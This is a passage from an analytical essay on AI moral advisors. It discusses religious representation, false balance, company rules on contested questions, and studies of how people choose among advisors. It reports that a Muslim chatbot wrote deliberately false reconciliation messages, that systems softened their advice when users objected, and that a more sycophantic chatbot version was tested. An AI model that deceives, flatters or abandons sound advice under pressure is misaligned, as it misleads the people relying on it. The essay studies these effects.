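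One published example casts doubt on the scoring too. When a user asked what to do after making many mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 ended its advice by suggesting they talk to a therapist, counsellor or "spiritual advisor". The answer got no credit, though a spiritual advisor is surely close to a religious leader. The results by topic are also hard to interpret. Wingate and colleagues conclude that models mention religion more readily on abstract questions, such as what happens after death, than on practical ones, such as grief. Brown repeated this in the press. But in one part of the results, answers about grief scored relatively high and those about meaning and purpose relatively low. The conclusion and these results may describe different sets of questions.

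People's expectations are a weak guide to what an answer should contain. Respondents thought religion might come up in an answer to "How old is the universe?", and the researchers counted a plain "13.8 billion years" as an omission. Adding a creation story would rarely improve an advisor's answer to that question. The case for mentioning religion is stronger for the daughter's question, since her relatives may hold a memorial service for her father every year and judge her decision partly in religious terms.

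Wingate and colleagues suggest that a model could offer religious resources as one possible path or ask whether the user wants them. Asking seems better, because the model can ask "Does your family's faith matter to this decision?" in one line without assuming that the daughter believes anything, and she can then explain that her brother's faith differs from her father's.

Both studies come from a consortium of universities, most of them religious, that wants AI to represent religion fairly. Several of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The researchers have a stake in the subject, but they published their questions and scoring rules, which makes it possible to see the weaknesses described above.

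### Checking for tokenism

Wingate and colleagues would give full marks to an answer that ended with "you could also pray about it." The suggestion would still be tokenism if the daughter's church had more to offer than that, or if it was unconnected to the rest of the advice. A builder can check for tokenism in three ways.

One way to check whether an advisor represents a tradition fairly is to ask adherents whether they recognise the portrayal. For example, the builder could show Orthodox Christians several accounts of how their church would approach a moral question about a farm, some written by the advisor and some by church members, without saying which are which. The raters would mark errors, note omissions and say whether anyone they know might hold such a view.

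*TALES* (2025) comes close to this method, though it concerns culture in general rather than ethics. People from across India worked with researchers to define the ways AI-written stories misrepresent their cultures, and a larger group of annotators then looked for those faults. The stories often got practices, norms and food wrong. Models that correctly answered direct questions about a culture still failed to use that knowledge in a story. A builder therefore can't rely on a quiz about Confucian doctrine to predict how a virtual Confucius will advise a grieving daughter. There seem to be no comparable ratings by Confucians or by people who live by Ubuntu.

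Researchers often use AI judges because they cost less than human judges. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, used AI agents to score Islamic writing by three systems. The general-purpose GPT-4o scored 3.93 out of 5 for accuracy, higher than two systems built for Muslims, Ansari AI (3.68) and Fanar (2.76). The agents could verify quotations, but a believer might also notice when an accurate text was cold or irrelevant.

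Some communities want more than a chance to rate the result. Inuit partners in *IKTRACE* (2026), a project on how academic papers represent Indigenous knowledge, stressed the right to control how others position their communities in writing. The project prepares its findings for community members to validate. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), researchers worked with educators in Hawai'i to design tools for auditing AI models, which mistranslate traditional stories and drop a letter of the Hawaiian alphabet. Few people speak Hawaiian, so these errors do more damage than similar mistakes about French would. The researchers also warn that companies can take a community's knowledge to train AI and give nothing back. Builders who take these concerns seriously have to accept that a community may refuse to take part. If it does, the advisor should tell the daughter that the nation has its own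 view of the land and that she should ask its members.

The builder can also test whether the advisor shows disagreement within a tradition. This involves collecting disputes that adherents consider legitimate and checking whether the advisor presents both sides and attributes them correctly, as the makers of some single-faith chatbots intend their products to do. The raters should come from more than one school. If Sunni raters approve of an account of Islam and Shia raters reject it, an average score would hide their disagreement.

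The last check is whether including the tradition changes the advisor's answers. The builder removes it, asks the same questions again, and counts how often the recommendation, the reasons or the follow-up questions differ. Traditions often agree, so an unchanged answer in a single case proves little. Adherents should therefore identify, before the test, cases in which their tradition ought to make a difference. If they expect a difference in 40 cases out of 100 and the answer changes in only two, the tradition has little influence on the advice. A tradition can also have influence but be reduced to a stereotype, as when an advisor recommends keeping the farm whenever a user mentions Confucius.

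*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) provides data on how much difference a tradition makes. Waleed Kadous, who attended the Anthropic event, and Benjamin Olsen tested whether an AI is good company for a Muslim. The idea comes from a saying of Muhammad that compares a good companion to a perfume seller whose scent rubs off on others. They wrote 140 everyday dilemmas based on a classical collection of texts about virtue. In each one, the user asks for advice and then objects to the reply. Two AI judges used the texts for each dilemma to score the replies from −1 (harmful) to +1 (counsel in the Prophet's manner). The table gives the scores after the user's objection.

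| System | Faith not stated | User says they are a practising Muslim | One-page guide added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | 0.28 | 0.70 |

The three general-purpose models gave very different advice when told the user was Muslim, so Islam affected the substance of their advice. But a Muslim who doesn't mention her religion misses most of this influence, which is another reason for an advisor to ask. The influence also weakened when the user objected. Every system's average score fell, and Ansari's fell by about 0.6 points when the user made a personal appeal or insisted that the advice was judgmental.

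A tradition can also make an answer worse. One user wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by telling each that the other had said affectionate things, though neither had. Ansari found a genuine saying that permits kindly untruths to make peace, called the plan highly praised and wrote the false messages. The judges gave this the lowest score. Gemini, with the guide, refused and wrote truthful messages instead. Some Muslims might agree with Ansari, since the saying does appear to allow such untruths. The test captures little of that disagreement, because Kadous and Olsen deliberately chose a collection that Muslims of different schools accept. In an earlier test that they cite, which covers seven schools of Islamic law, the best model answered correctly only 68% of the time.

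### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test Keane's objection by asking Catholics, Sunni Muslims, Native Hawaiians and people who live by Ubuntu to rate three accounts of how their tradition would handle the same dilemma. One account would come from a model given a list of the tradition's principles, another from the same model given members' own stories of similar decisions, and the third from a member. If Keane is right, Hawaiians and Ubuntu raters should rate the account based on principles much lower than the member's, while Catholics and Muslims should rate it only slightly lower. If the gap is about the same across all four groups, extracting principles may lose something but does not particularly favour scriptural faiths.

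Anthropic could test its consultations in a similar way without publishing what anyone said in confidence. It would need to identify a change to the constitution or to Claude's training that resulted from the meetings, then have adherents who did not attend compare Claude's advice from before and after the change, without knowing which was which. If they saw no difference, the meetings would not have made the advice more representative, though they might still have been worthwhile for other reasons.

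The right rule for choosing which traditions to include depends on whom the advisor is for, so a rating study cannot settle it. But a study could show that a rule includes traditions the builder cannot yet portray well. If Hawaiian raters would rather have their ethics left out than described by the best account a model could write, the advisor should refer users to a person who can speak for the tradition.

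## Telling real moral disagreement from false balance

An advisor could portray every tradition faithfully and still mislead the daughter through false balance, which is presenting views as equally well supported when they are not. Media critics made the term familiar by applying it to news reports that gave equal standing to climate scientists and people who deny climate change.

If a user asks whether slavery in the American South was wrong, an advisor should say that it was. Slaveholders cited the Bible and Aristotle and claimed that enslaved people lived better than factory workers, while abolitionists pointed to whippings and broken families. Presenting these arguments as two sides of a debate would be historically accurate, but it would suggest to the user that the question is still open. Several perspectives can still help, because a Kantian, a utilitarian and a Christian abolitionist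 condemn slavery for different reasons.

In the farm case, people who know all the facts and wish the family well could still disagree about what to do. If an advisor told the daughter that any decent person would sell, it would be presenting a false consensus, the opposite mistake to false balance. Designers who worry about only one of these mistakes are likely to make the other.

### Three ways to create false balance

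Each of these errors could appear in a reply to the daughter.

| Error | What the advisor might write | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Including an indefensible view | "Some feel that your brother gave up his claim on the family when he became a Bahá'í." | Leave this out as a reason, since his religion has no bearing on whether he deserves treatment |
| Giving unequal views equal space | Half the reply explains why even a lease would betray her father | Give this strict view a sentence or two |
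| Presenting a factual dispute as a moral one | "Your cousin values natural healing, while you value medicine." | Say what doctors know about whether the treatment works |

An advisor can decline to count a view as a reason and still tell users that people hold it. If an uncle is likely to bring up the brother's religion, the advisor can warn the daughter and help her prepare an answer. A student who asks how slaveholders defended slavery has asked a historical question and should get a full answer.

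The factual error is probably the easiest to miss, because talk of differing values sounds respectful. But a moral question may remain after the facts are settled. If the treatment works for one patient in ten, the family still has to decide how much to give up for that chance.

### Four tests for including a view

Designers need a way to decide which views are defensible. Four tests are plausible, and today all four would exclude a defence of slavery and allow arguments for selling, keeping or leasing the farm. Their results differ on questions that are still in dispute, and would have differed in the past.

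One test for which views to include is whether the public accepts them, the idea behind the Overton window. In 1850 slavery was legal in 15 US states, and many Northerners who disliked it thought immediate abolition was extreme. The test would have included the slaveholders' view and might have excluded the abolitionists'. The result also depends on whose opinion counts. Most people in South Carolina were enslaved, so a poll of everyone there might well have favored abolition.

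Expert judgment has a poor record on slavery too. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and Thomas Dew, who became president of the College of William & Mary, wrote a well-known defence of slavery in 1832. Experts and the public can still disagree widely today. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, about three quarters judged capital punishment impermissible, while polls find that about half of Americans support it for murder. An advisor that followed the philosophers would treat the view of about half the country as marginal.

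A third test is whether people would still hold a view after learning the facts, hearing the other side and imagining themselves in the place of everyone affected. This comes closest to explaining what was wrong with the defence of slavery, which relied on false beliefs about Black people and on refusing to listen to them. But nobody can put a whole society through this, so the designer or the AI has to guess the result. The test also fails against someone who is consistent enough, such as the Nazi imagined by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who was so committed that he would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish.

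The last test is compatibility with basic rights. It quickly rules out slavery, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has prohibited since 1948. But the result depends on who wrote the list of rights. In 1857 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dred Scott* that the Constitution protected slaveholders' property in human beings. Rights can also conflict, as in the abortion debate, where each side appeals to a right. The test should apply to answers rather than to whole theories. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, called natural rights nonsense, so a designer who excluded every theory that denies them would lose one of the main perspectives on the farm case.

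No combination of the four tests would have been safe in 1850, but using them for different purposes limits the harm. Basic rights can rule out options that the advisor should never recommend. Expert judgment and informed reflection can guide how much space the advisor gives a view. Public acceptance is the best guide to which views the user will meet, and the advisor can report those views as facts about what people believe. When the tests give different results, as they do for capital punishment, the advisor can tell the user.

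### Checking validity as well as coverage

An advisor that gets credit for every view it mentions has an incentive to include bad ones, so Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to measure validity as well as coverage. They count a view as valid if people support it or regard it as defensible.

Suppose the list of defensible views on slavery has one entry, that it was wrong. A reply that gives only this view scores 100% on both coverage and validity. If the reply adds that slavery was acceptable by the standards of its time, validity drops to 50% but coverage stays at 100%, so measuring coverage alone would not reveal the problem.

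The check depends on the quality of the list. If researchers had compiled it by interviewing white Southerners in 1850, the balanced reply would have scored 100% on both measures. "Support" and "regard as defensible" are also different standards, because people can support a view that nobody could defend well. Wu and Bodhwani acknowledge that the result depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible and how the researchers handled disagreement among the judges. They suggest that the list could vary between groups of people. That would show how the result depends on the people consulted, but a designer would still have to choose a group. They also want researchers to check AI judges against human ones, particularly on perspectives that the AI judges don't know well.

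Neither measure would catch the other two errors. Both count views and ignore how much space each one gets, and a factual claim can pass as a moral view if enough people hold it. To detect unequal treatment, a designer could borrow a measure that Wu and Bodhwani use for comparing a model's answers with a population's:

distance = ½ × sum over views of |share of space − share of support|

Suppose 93% of experts accept a claim, 5% are uncertain and 2% reject it, but a reply gives half its space to the case for the claim and half to the case against. The distance between the reply's split and the experts' is ½ × (0.43 + 0.05 + 0.48) = 0.48, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

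A model's predicted distribution of answers can be close to a group's actual distribution and still omit a view. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a group's answers divide 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance between the two is only 0.1, but the model has left out a view that one person in ten holds. On moral questions, popularity is also at most a rough guide to how much attention an argument deserves, since giving views space in proportion to their support would have left the first abolitionists with very little.

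### How balanced presentation misleads readers

*The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* argues that a layperson can rationally draw the wrong conclusion from a balanced report, because the report may be her only evidence about a specialised subject. Readers naturally assume that a reporter has a reason for quoting both sides. The daughter would make the same assumption about two columns of equal length.

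An obvious remedy for false balance is to say how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether presenting both sides still misleads people who have the exact numbers. In three versions of an experiment, nearly 800 Americans saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated each film's overall score out of 100. Some also read an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst, labelled as such.

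People who read the two excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films they disagreed about. They rated the good films 1.6 to 4.9 points lower than people who saw only the numbers. The effect was small, but largest in the version where people had to rate each excerpt first, and therefore read it properly. A user who asks for advice about her own life will probably read the arguments at least as closely.

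In that version, some people read two typical reviews instead of the extremes. Everyone then rated how much the critics agreed across the ten films. The average rating was 2.5 for those who read opposing excerpts, 3.6 for those who saw only the numbers and 4.5 for those who read typical reviews. So the choice of examples can exaggerate agreement as well as disagreement.

Koehler then gave each of 402 people one of four economic statements and showed them what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel overwhelmingly accepted two of the statements. For instance, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The economists were divided on the other two, including whether a higher minimum wage would reduce jobs for low-skilled workers. Half the participants also read one comment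 from each side.

For the two settled statements, the comments clearly lowered people's impression of how far the economists agreed. Readers of the comments were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. For the two disputed statements, the comments made little difference to perceived agreement. Presenting both sides, as a map of the farm case would, therefore seems to do little harm where people really are divided. Showing the percentages before rather than after the comments made no difference to perceived agreement.

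Everyone in these experiments saw the numbers, so the results don't show that the numbers are useless. Other studies suggest that information about expert agreement helps. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view lowered people's estimates of expert agreement, even when a mainstream view accompanied it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, a statement emphasising the expert consensus then reduced the weight readers gave the contrarians. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, telling readers about the consensus before they read a falsely balanced article strongly affected their estimates of that consensus. A clear statement therefore corrects part of the distortion, but Koehler's results suggest that some remains.

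Journalists can also show which side has better support without giving a number. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) describes two ways to do this. Outnumbering is inviting more speakers from the better-supported side, and forewarning is telling the audience beforehand that a balanced debate can mislead. An AI advisor could likewise give three arguments for the better-supported side and one for the other, or open with "Almost nobody who has studied this accepts the second view."

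Correcting people's picture of expert opinion may not change their own beliefs. In the inoculation study, the falsely balanced articles lowered estimates of scientific agreement but had no significant effect on acceptance of climate change, trust in scientists or support for climate policy. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* found that telling people about a strong consensus on genetically modified food raised their belief in its safety from 4.02 to 4.37 on the study's scale. A similar message about climate change had no effect, perhaps because belief was already high (5.44 without the message).

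### Applying the findings to moral questions

None of these experiments involved a moral question. Their results apply most directly to factual disputes within moral ones, such as whether the brother's treatment works. They probably also apply to estimates of how many people hold a moral view, because that is also a question of fact. The film experiment supports this, because the excerpts distorted readers' estimates even though critics' verdicts are value judgments.

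The remedy carries over less well to moral questions. Agreement among climate scientists is strong evidence because they have tested their claims against measurements. Agreement among moral philosophers is weaker evidence about morality, and agreement among the public is weaker still, as the history of slavery shows. If an advisor told the daughter that 70% of people would lease the farm, she could reasonably ask why that should matter to her. The advisor has to convey the weight of the reasons instead, for example by pointing out that a defence of slavery ignores the interests of the people it harms most. Designers can't look up that weight the way they could look up a survey of economists.

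People also hold many moral opinions strongly, whereas Koehler deliberately chose subjects on which they would not have strong opinions. He suggests that strong opinions might make it easier to dismiss a dissenting expert. If so, they could protect readers from false balance about slavery, but false balance would be most dangerous on newer questions, such as how to treat AI systems or edit embryos, where few people have settled views.

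Researchers could test this by adapting his second experiment. They would give people some moral questions on which a large group mostly agrees and some on which it is evenly divided, along with the exact percentages. Half the participants would also read one argument from each side. Researchers should then measure how much agreement people perceive and what they think is right, since an advisor's effect on people's own moral views matters more.

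### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies publish rules that distinguish contested questions from settled ones, but they draw the line differently. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinion on divisive ones. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. The constitution says that this reticence does not permit false balance, and that Claude should state clear facts plainly, even unwelcome ones. This approach is close to the test of informed reflection.

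In an early 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told the model to take an objective point of view, which TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". OpenAI made an exception for questions it treated as settled because neutrality would contradict fundamental human rights, such as "is slavery wrong?" Another example answered yes to "Do Black lives matter?" On ethical questions where people can reasonably disagree, the model was generally supposed to describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.

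OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters when people present factual claims as moral ones. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that in October the company reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, minimising harm and supporting people's ability to make their own decisions. The new text says that a model should raise consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but should not treat its guess about her eventual decision as her decision. Such an advisor could ask the daughter why her father wanted the promise, but could not assume that she would sell after thinking it over.

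Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The examples about slavery and Black lives have the same weakness. Because they are clear cases, the model still has to work out how far capital punishment or eating meat is open to real moral disagreement.

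OpenAI has a reason to leave such gaps. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey by their own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But a company already adjudicates some moral questions when it tells its model which ones are settled.

These rules were heavily influenced by worries about politics, where people seldom ask for a verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations, and people more often asked things like where a candidate stood on an issue. A neutral answer gives these users what they asked for. It is less helpful to someone who asks whether she treated her brother badly, because people who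 ask about right and wrong nearly always want the answer, as Cheng, Lam and colleagues found.

Both companies' rules also depend on what informed people currently agree about or which rights they recognise. Given the opinions and laws of 1850, a model that followed either company's rules might well have stayed neutral about slavery.

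## Which advisor people pick when several are offered

A neutral answer, a set of mentors and a map of options all leave the weighing to the user and rely on her not to simply take the most convenient view. If the daughter is tired of farming, a map can give her an excuse to sell, or she could consult one mentor after another until one approves. Adding mentors makes this easier. If each of four mentors had a 40% chance of approving the sale, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval would be about 87%.

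### Choosing well when nobody agrees on the answer

People who know all the facts still disagree about the farm, so researchers can't mark the daughter's choice right or wrong, but they can check how she made it. Her choice is informed if she considered the facts that could change it, such as how much the lease would raise and whether the hospital wants full payment in advance. She understands the other side if she can explain the case for keeping the farm well enough to satisfy someone who believes it. Her choice is stable if she still endorses it months later, or after hearing the same arguments in a different order.

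Stability is the weakest of these signs, because someone who has sold a farm and can't easily get it back has a strong motive to persuade herself that she was right. Understanding the other side is better evidence, but a good lawyer can state an opponent's case without being moved by it.

A more direct test for convenience is whether she would accept the same advisor's reasoning if it led to a conclusion she disliked. If she finds the Stoic wise when he accepts a sale but cold when he tells her to keep her word, she is probably choosing by the conclusion. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the conclusion an advisor reaches.

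A convenient choice of mentor can still be the right one, and choosing a mentor from one's own tradition may not be convenient. For example, a devout Catholic who consults only a Catholic mentor may get stricter advice than a utilitarian mentor would give her.

### An advisor with shared reasons and the opposite decision

The closest experiment to this question is *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, by Eunkyu Park and colleagues. In it, 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom first filled in a 21-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. They each then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics or leave a stable job for an art residency.

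In every dilemma, two values supported different options. The researchers assumed that a participant's values supported the option linked to the value she had scored higher. They then showed her replies from three chatbots, called Blue, Green and Pink, and asked which she would want to consult about a similar decision of her own. Each chatbot's replies related to her values in the same way throughout.

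In one dilemma, someone must choose between going to a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. The table shows how each type of advisor replies to a participant who ranks caring for others above personal success, and the share of choices that type received across all eight dilemmas.

| Match with the participant's values | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
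|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows Maya that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Turning up shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home and prepare | Caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Neither | Stay home and prepare | An argument from success at work | Not offered |

Participants chose the advisor that shared only their reasons significantly more often than either of the others. They should have chosen it least often if they only wanted an advisor to approve the option their values favoured. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it starts from something they care about. The daughter, for example, might value a mentor who shares her concern for her brother but argues that keeping the farm would serve him better in the long run.

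The preference did not carry over to new tasks, where no advisor was clearly ahead. Participants considered six situations, including an apology, a charity donation and the screening of job candidates, and said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which they would allow to act for them. They also chose whether to let an advisor draft replies to five friends who wanted advice. This time they relied on their impressions of the advisors, without seeing what each would say. Compared with the first part, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that matched only on reasons towards the one that matched on both counts.

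Participants refused all three advisors in 12% of choices about consulting one, 27% about having one draft a message, and 38% about letting one act on their behalf. The figures for consulting and acting are comparable because they concern the same six situations. For drafting, the third of participants whose questionnaire scores showed the strongest priorities refused 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. If a builder offers several advisors, people with the strongest priorities may therefore be the most likely to use none of them.

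### Other explanations for the 40%

For each dilemma, the experiment offered three advisors. Two recommended the option favoured by the participant's values, and one recommended the other option. Participants chose one of the first two 60% of the time. That is below the 67% expected if they picked an advisor at random, but above the 50% expected if they first picked a side at random. Whether participants leaned towards or against the decision their values favoured therefore depends on which baseline is used.

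The second reading is plausible, because the two advisors on the same side were hard to tell apart. Other people who compared pairs of replies recommending the same option rated the difference in reasons at only 3.02 out of 5 on average. The two advisors may therefore have split the votes of people who liked their recommendation. If the researchers had also shown the fourth reply they had written, which differed in both recommendation and reasons, each side would have had two advisors.

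The opposite decision may also not have been the inconvenient one, because the researchers matched the advisors to questionnaire scores, not to what participants wanted to do. A caring person who dreads the presentation may want permission to stay home, and the advisor that matched only her reasons gives it in the name of friendship. Participants tended to rank concern for others above success and status, and the preference for this advisor appeared stronger in the dilemmas that set those values against each other. In these cases it often recommended the more self-interested option and justified it by concern for others. A daughter who is tired of farming would welcome advice to sell the farm for her brother's sake.

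The result counts against the idea that people only want to hear the verdict their values favour, but it doesn't rule out that they choose the advisor whose advice is most convenient. Participants had nothing at stake, and they said whom they would ask, not whom they would follow. Someone can enjoy a challenging opinion and then do what she had already planned. The researchers did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

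### The pull of agreeable information

Psychologists have studied a similar choice for decades under the name selective exposure. In a typical experiment, people state an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of articles, half of which support that opinion or decision. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 300 sets of results from such studies. On average, people were almost twice as likely to choose information that agreed with them as information that did not, an effect size of 0.36.

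The preference was stronger on questions connected to people's lasting values, such as abortion or how to raise children (0.51), than on other questions (0.24), which is a bad sign for moral advice. However, it reversed, with an effect size of −0.39, when opposing information was more useful for what people had to do next, such as debating the issue. This reversal is based on only 11 sets of results.

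The reversal may help explain why participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* liked the dissenting advisor. People who ask for advice can use considerations they haven't thought of, whereas many participants in the older studies had already committed themselves. Most participants in those older studies were university students choosing articles in a laboratory, so the figures may not transfer exactly to people choosing between chatbots.

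Real stakes could make people's choices more biased. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* found that people faced with a suggested threat to their health tended to choose reassuring information, perhaps even when it conflicted with their own opinion, though the researchers call this conclusion tentative. *Refugees in the media* reviews other experiments in which people sought more support for their worldview after being reminded of death or of dangers such as terrorism. The daughter is thinking about her sick brother and dead father, so her situation is more threatening than that of someone reading about a stranger's birthday party.

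People also avoid facts that would make a selfish choice uncomfortable. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang, people chose between $6 and $5 for themselves. They could click to see, for free, how each choice affected another person's payment, but nearly half never did. The daughter could similarly avoid asking her brother what he wants, and adding more mentors would not make up for the missing information.

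### Choosing between AI systems

Recent experiments on politics and facts offer people AI systems with different leanings. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two fact-checking chatbots, one relying on left-leaning news outlets and the other on right-leaning ones. They cite preliminary evidence that Republicans on the social network X tend to pick Grok over the more neutral Perplexity for fact-checks. In their own experiments, either chatbot could move people's trust in a headline towards the truth, so the choice between them mattered less than one might fear. But the chatbots also influenced people's trust when the chatbots were wrong.

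Partisan differences in which AI system people choose can persist even when people are paid to be accurate. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and then chose one, knowing that they would earn money for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points in an initial task and 20 in a later one with payment. Participants returned to a system they had previously preferred 71% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Brand loyalty explains only part of this, since the published figures imply a rate of about 65% when the researchers hid the systems' names.

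In these experiments people could often tell, or guess, which side a system was on, whereas Blue, Green and Pink had no such labels. The name of a virtual Confucius or a Catholic mentor would show its tradition, so the political results may better predict how people choose among such mentors. But choosing a system from one's own side is easier to criticise when the question is factual, because facts don't depend on which party someone supports. A Confucian who prefers a Confucian mentor on a question about her father may simply think that tradition is wiser.

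People did not prefer a more flattering chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, and let them discuss some of these with a chatbot. In the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported what the user was inclined to do, compared with 77% in a more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the latter difference could be due to chance. They may still have been content with the amount of flattery in the ordinary version. Participants were also less likely to want an AI's help with moral tasks than with other tasks.

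Users' choices can also change the advisors. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of each of three language models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. Depending on the model, the two copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new questions on which the parties disagree. In a smaller test, drawing both copies' feedback from the whole population cut the disagreement from 32% to 4%. If a builder trained each mentor on its own visitors' ratings, a virtual Epictetus popular with people who want to sell could gradually start giving answers that approve of selling. The builder could instead have people who know Stoicism well rate the answers, since an average visitor is a poor judge of what Epictetus would say.

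### Whether several advisors are too many

Another worry is choice overload, the idea that having many options makes people less satisfied or less willing to choose. A 2010 meta-analysis of 50 experiments found almost no effect on average, but results varied widely between studies. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found a significant effect after accounting for the conditions under which people chose. For example, overload is more likely when the options are hard to compare and people are unsure what they want.

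Both conditions apply to the daughter. But most of this research concerns consumer products, and some of it compares six options with two dozen or more, so it gives little reason to think three or four mentors would be too many. A builder with twenty traditions could offer a few first and let her ask for others. The choice of those first few would then matter, because people tend to return to a system they already know.

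### Making a convenient choice harder

None of the remedies below has a direct test with moral advisors, but related experiments suggest which are most promising.

One option is to ask the daughter which mentors she wants to hear before she reads any of them. In experiments by Eva Jonas and her colleagues, which Hart and colleagues include, people who chose articles one at a time preferred those that agreed with them about three times as strongly as people who chose all their articles at once (1.25 against 0.40 in the first study). In a later study, the difference disappeared when the researchers directed people's attention to the information itself. A chatbot conversation usually runs one reply at a time, like the condition that produced the stronger preference.

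An advisor can also show her how the opposing case could be useful. It might say, "Your uncle will probably object to a sale. Would you like to hear his best argument before you talk to him?" This resembles the situation in which people preferred opposing information, and it is honest because she will have to talk to him. It wouldn't work for a decision that nobody else will hear about.

Builders can easily change the order of advisors and the defaults. Park and colleagues shuffled the order of the replies for each dilemma so that no advisor benefited from always coming first. A default could pair the advisor a user picks with one who disagrees, while letting the user dismiss the second. Users would probably keep this pairing, because people often stay with what they have. But the builder would then choose the dissenting advisor, and a weak one would make the user's first choice look better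 than it is.

An advisor who presents an opposing view should say plainly that it is opposing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), chatbots claimed to belong to the participant's party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Participants were especially likely to miss the disagreement when the chatbot claimed to share their party, possibly because the chatbots were so respectful. A mentor who shares the daughter's concern for her brother could argue against the sale so gently that she mistakes the argument for approval.

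Softening criticism with praise seems to achieve little. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing arguments had more effect when the chatbot also gave more supporting ones. This evidence is weak because the conversations they compared also differed in other ways.

The most demanding remedy is for the advisor to ask the daughter, before she settles on selling, to answer the best argument for keeping the farm. This should expose a choice based only on convenience, and it gives her practice for the conversation with her uncle. It also takes effort. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), participants who had to argue with an AI opponent that opened with a provocative remark rated the mental load at 7.02 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.41 for people who did a writing task without AI. The typical dialogue lasted 16 minutes. The daughter could manage that once for a decision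 of this size, but if an advisor required it for every question, many users would switch to a chatbot that didn't.

### An experiment with real decisions

To settle this, researchers would need to study people who face a real decision within weeks, such as whether to lend money to a relative or move a parent into a care home. Before giving any advice, they would ask each person which option seems right, which would be easiest for them, and which way they are leaning. The answers would let researchers distinguish what people believe is right from what is convenient for them, which the questionnaire scores in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* could not do.

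Participants would then see four advisors, including one that differs from them in both decision and reasons. One group would choose an advisor freely, a second would get one at random, and a third would choose with a remedy in place, such as having to answer the opposing case. Afterwards, everyone would explain the other side's position, and people who hold that position would judge the explanations without knowing which group they came from. The researchers would also check whether participants had learned the relevant facts, and ask them six months later whether they would still make the same decision.

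If convenience drives the choice, people in the first group should favour advisors that recommend the easiest option, even when they had said another option seemed right. They should also explain the other side worse than people who got an advisor at random. If they explain it equally well, letting users choose does less harm than its critics fear. The researchers would have to exclude cases in which one option is clearly wrong, because assigning anyone an advisor that argues for it would be unethical. The experiment would therefore provide no evidence about people like Klincewicz's John, who needs to hear that his convenient view is mistaken.

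## How far AI advice moves people's moral judgments

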